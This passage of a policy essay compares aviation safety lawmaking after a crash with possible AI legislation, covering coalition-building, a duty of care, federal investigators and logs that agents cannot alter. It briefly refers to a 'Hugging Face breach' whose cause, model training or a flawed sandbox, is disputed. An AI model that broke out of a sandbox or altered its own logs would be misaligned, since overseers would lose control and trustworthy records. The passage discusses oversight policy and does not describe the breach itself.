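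The investigation's limits may have influenced the debate more than its findings did. Senator Blumenthal argued for mandatory audits by citing gaps in what OpenAI had shown METR and Redwood, and the proposal for a federal investigator was based partly on the same complaint. Future investigators could make their influence easier to trace by numbering their recommendations and publishing a comparison of them with each bill, as the NTSB did in February.

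### Votes before agreement

Some people would say that focusing on a shared account is misplaced, because policy needs only enough votes, and the people casting them don't have to agree on why. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that policy tends to change when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics come together. ADS-B In fits this pattern well, since the proposal was ready in 2008, the crash drew attention to the problem, and political support still took almost two more years.

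The February 2026 vote supports the same view. The ROTOR Act failed even though a clear majority of the House backed it and the NTSB had explained the crash in great detail. Negotiators didn't need a better explanation of the crash to settle the last dispute, which was over military flights. They narrowed an existing exemption but kept it for special missions.

A coalition on AI could form in the same way. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar might agree on a duty of care without agreeing whether the model's training or a bad sandbox caused the Hugging Face breach. Developers might accept the duty if it came with an end to state AI laws, and some Democrats might give up those laws in return for government testing. Stan reports that the negotiators mainly disagreed about who would run the tests.

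But a winning coalition can also form behind a measure that doesn't work, as Posner thought had happened in Congress with the intelligence law of 2004. The airlines, the military and two powerful committee chairs backed the first version of the ALERT Act, which would have ordered another study of a technology the NTSB had been recommending since 2008. The board could not have passed a bill by itself, but it could show legislators that this one left out the main remedy, and the committees changed it within a month.

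An AI investigator would be most likely to have similar influence by recommending measures that several factions could support for their own reasons. Ro Khanna and Neil Chilson, for example, could both support a rule that developers keep logs their agents cannot alter. Khanna would need the logs to determine what training had produced, and Chilson to determine whether the operator had been careful.
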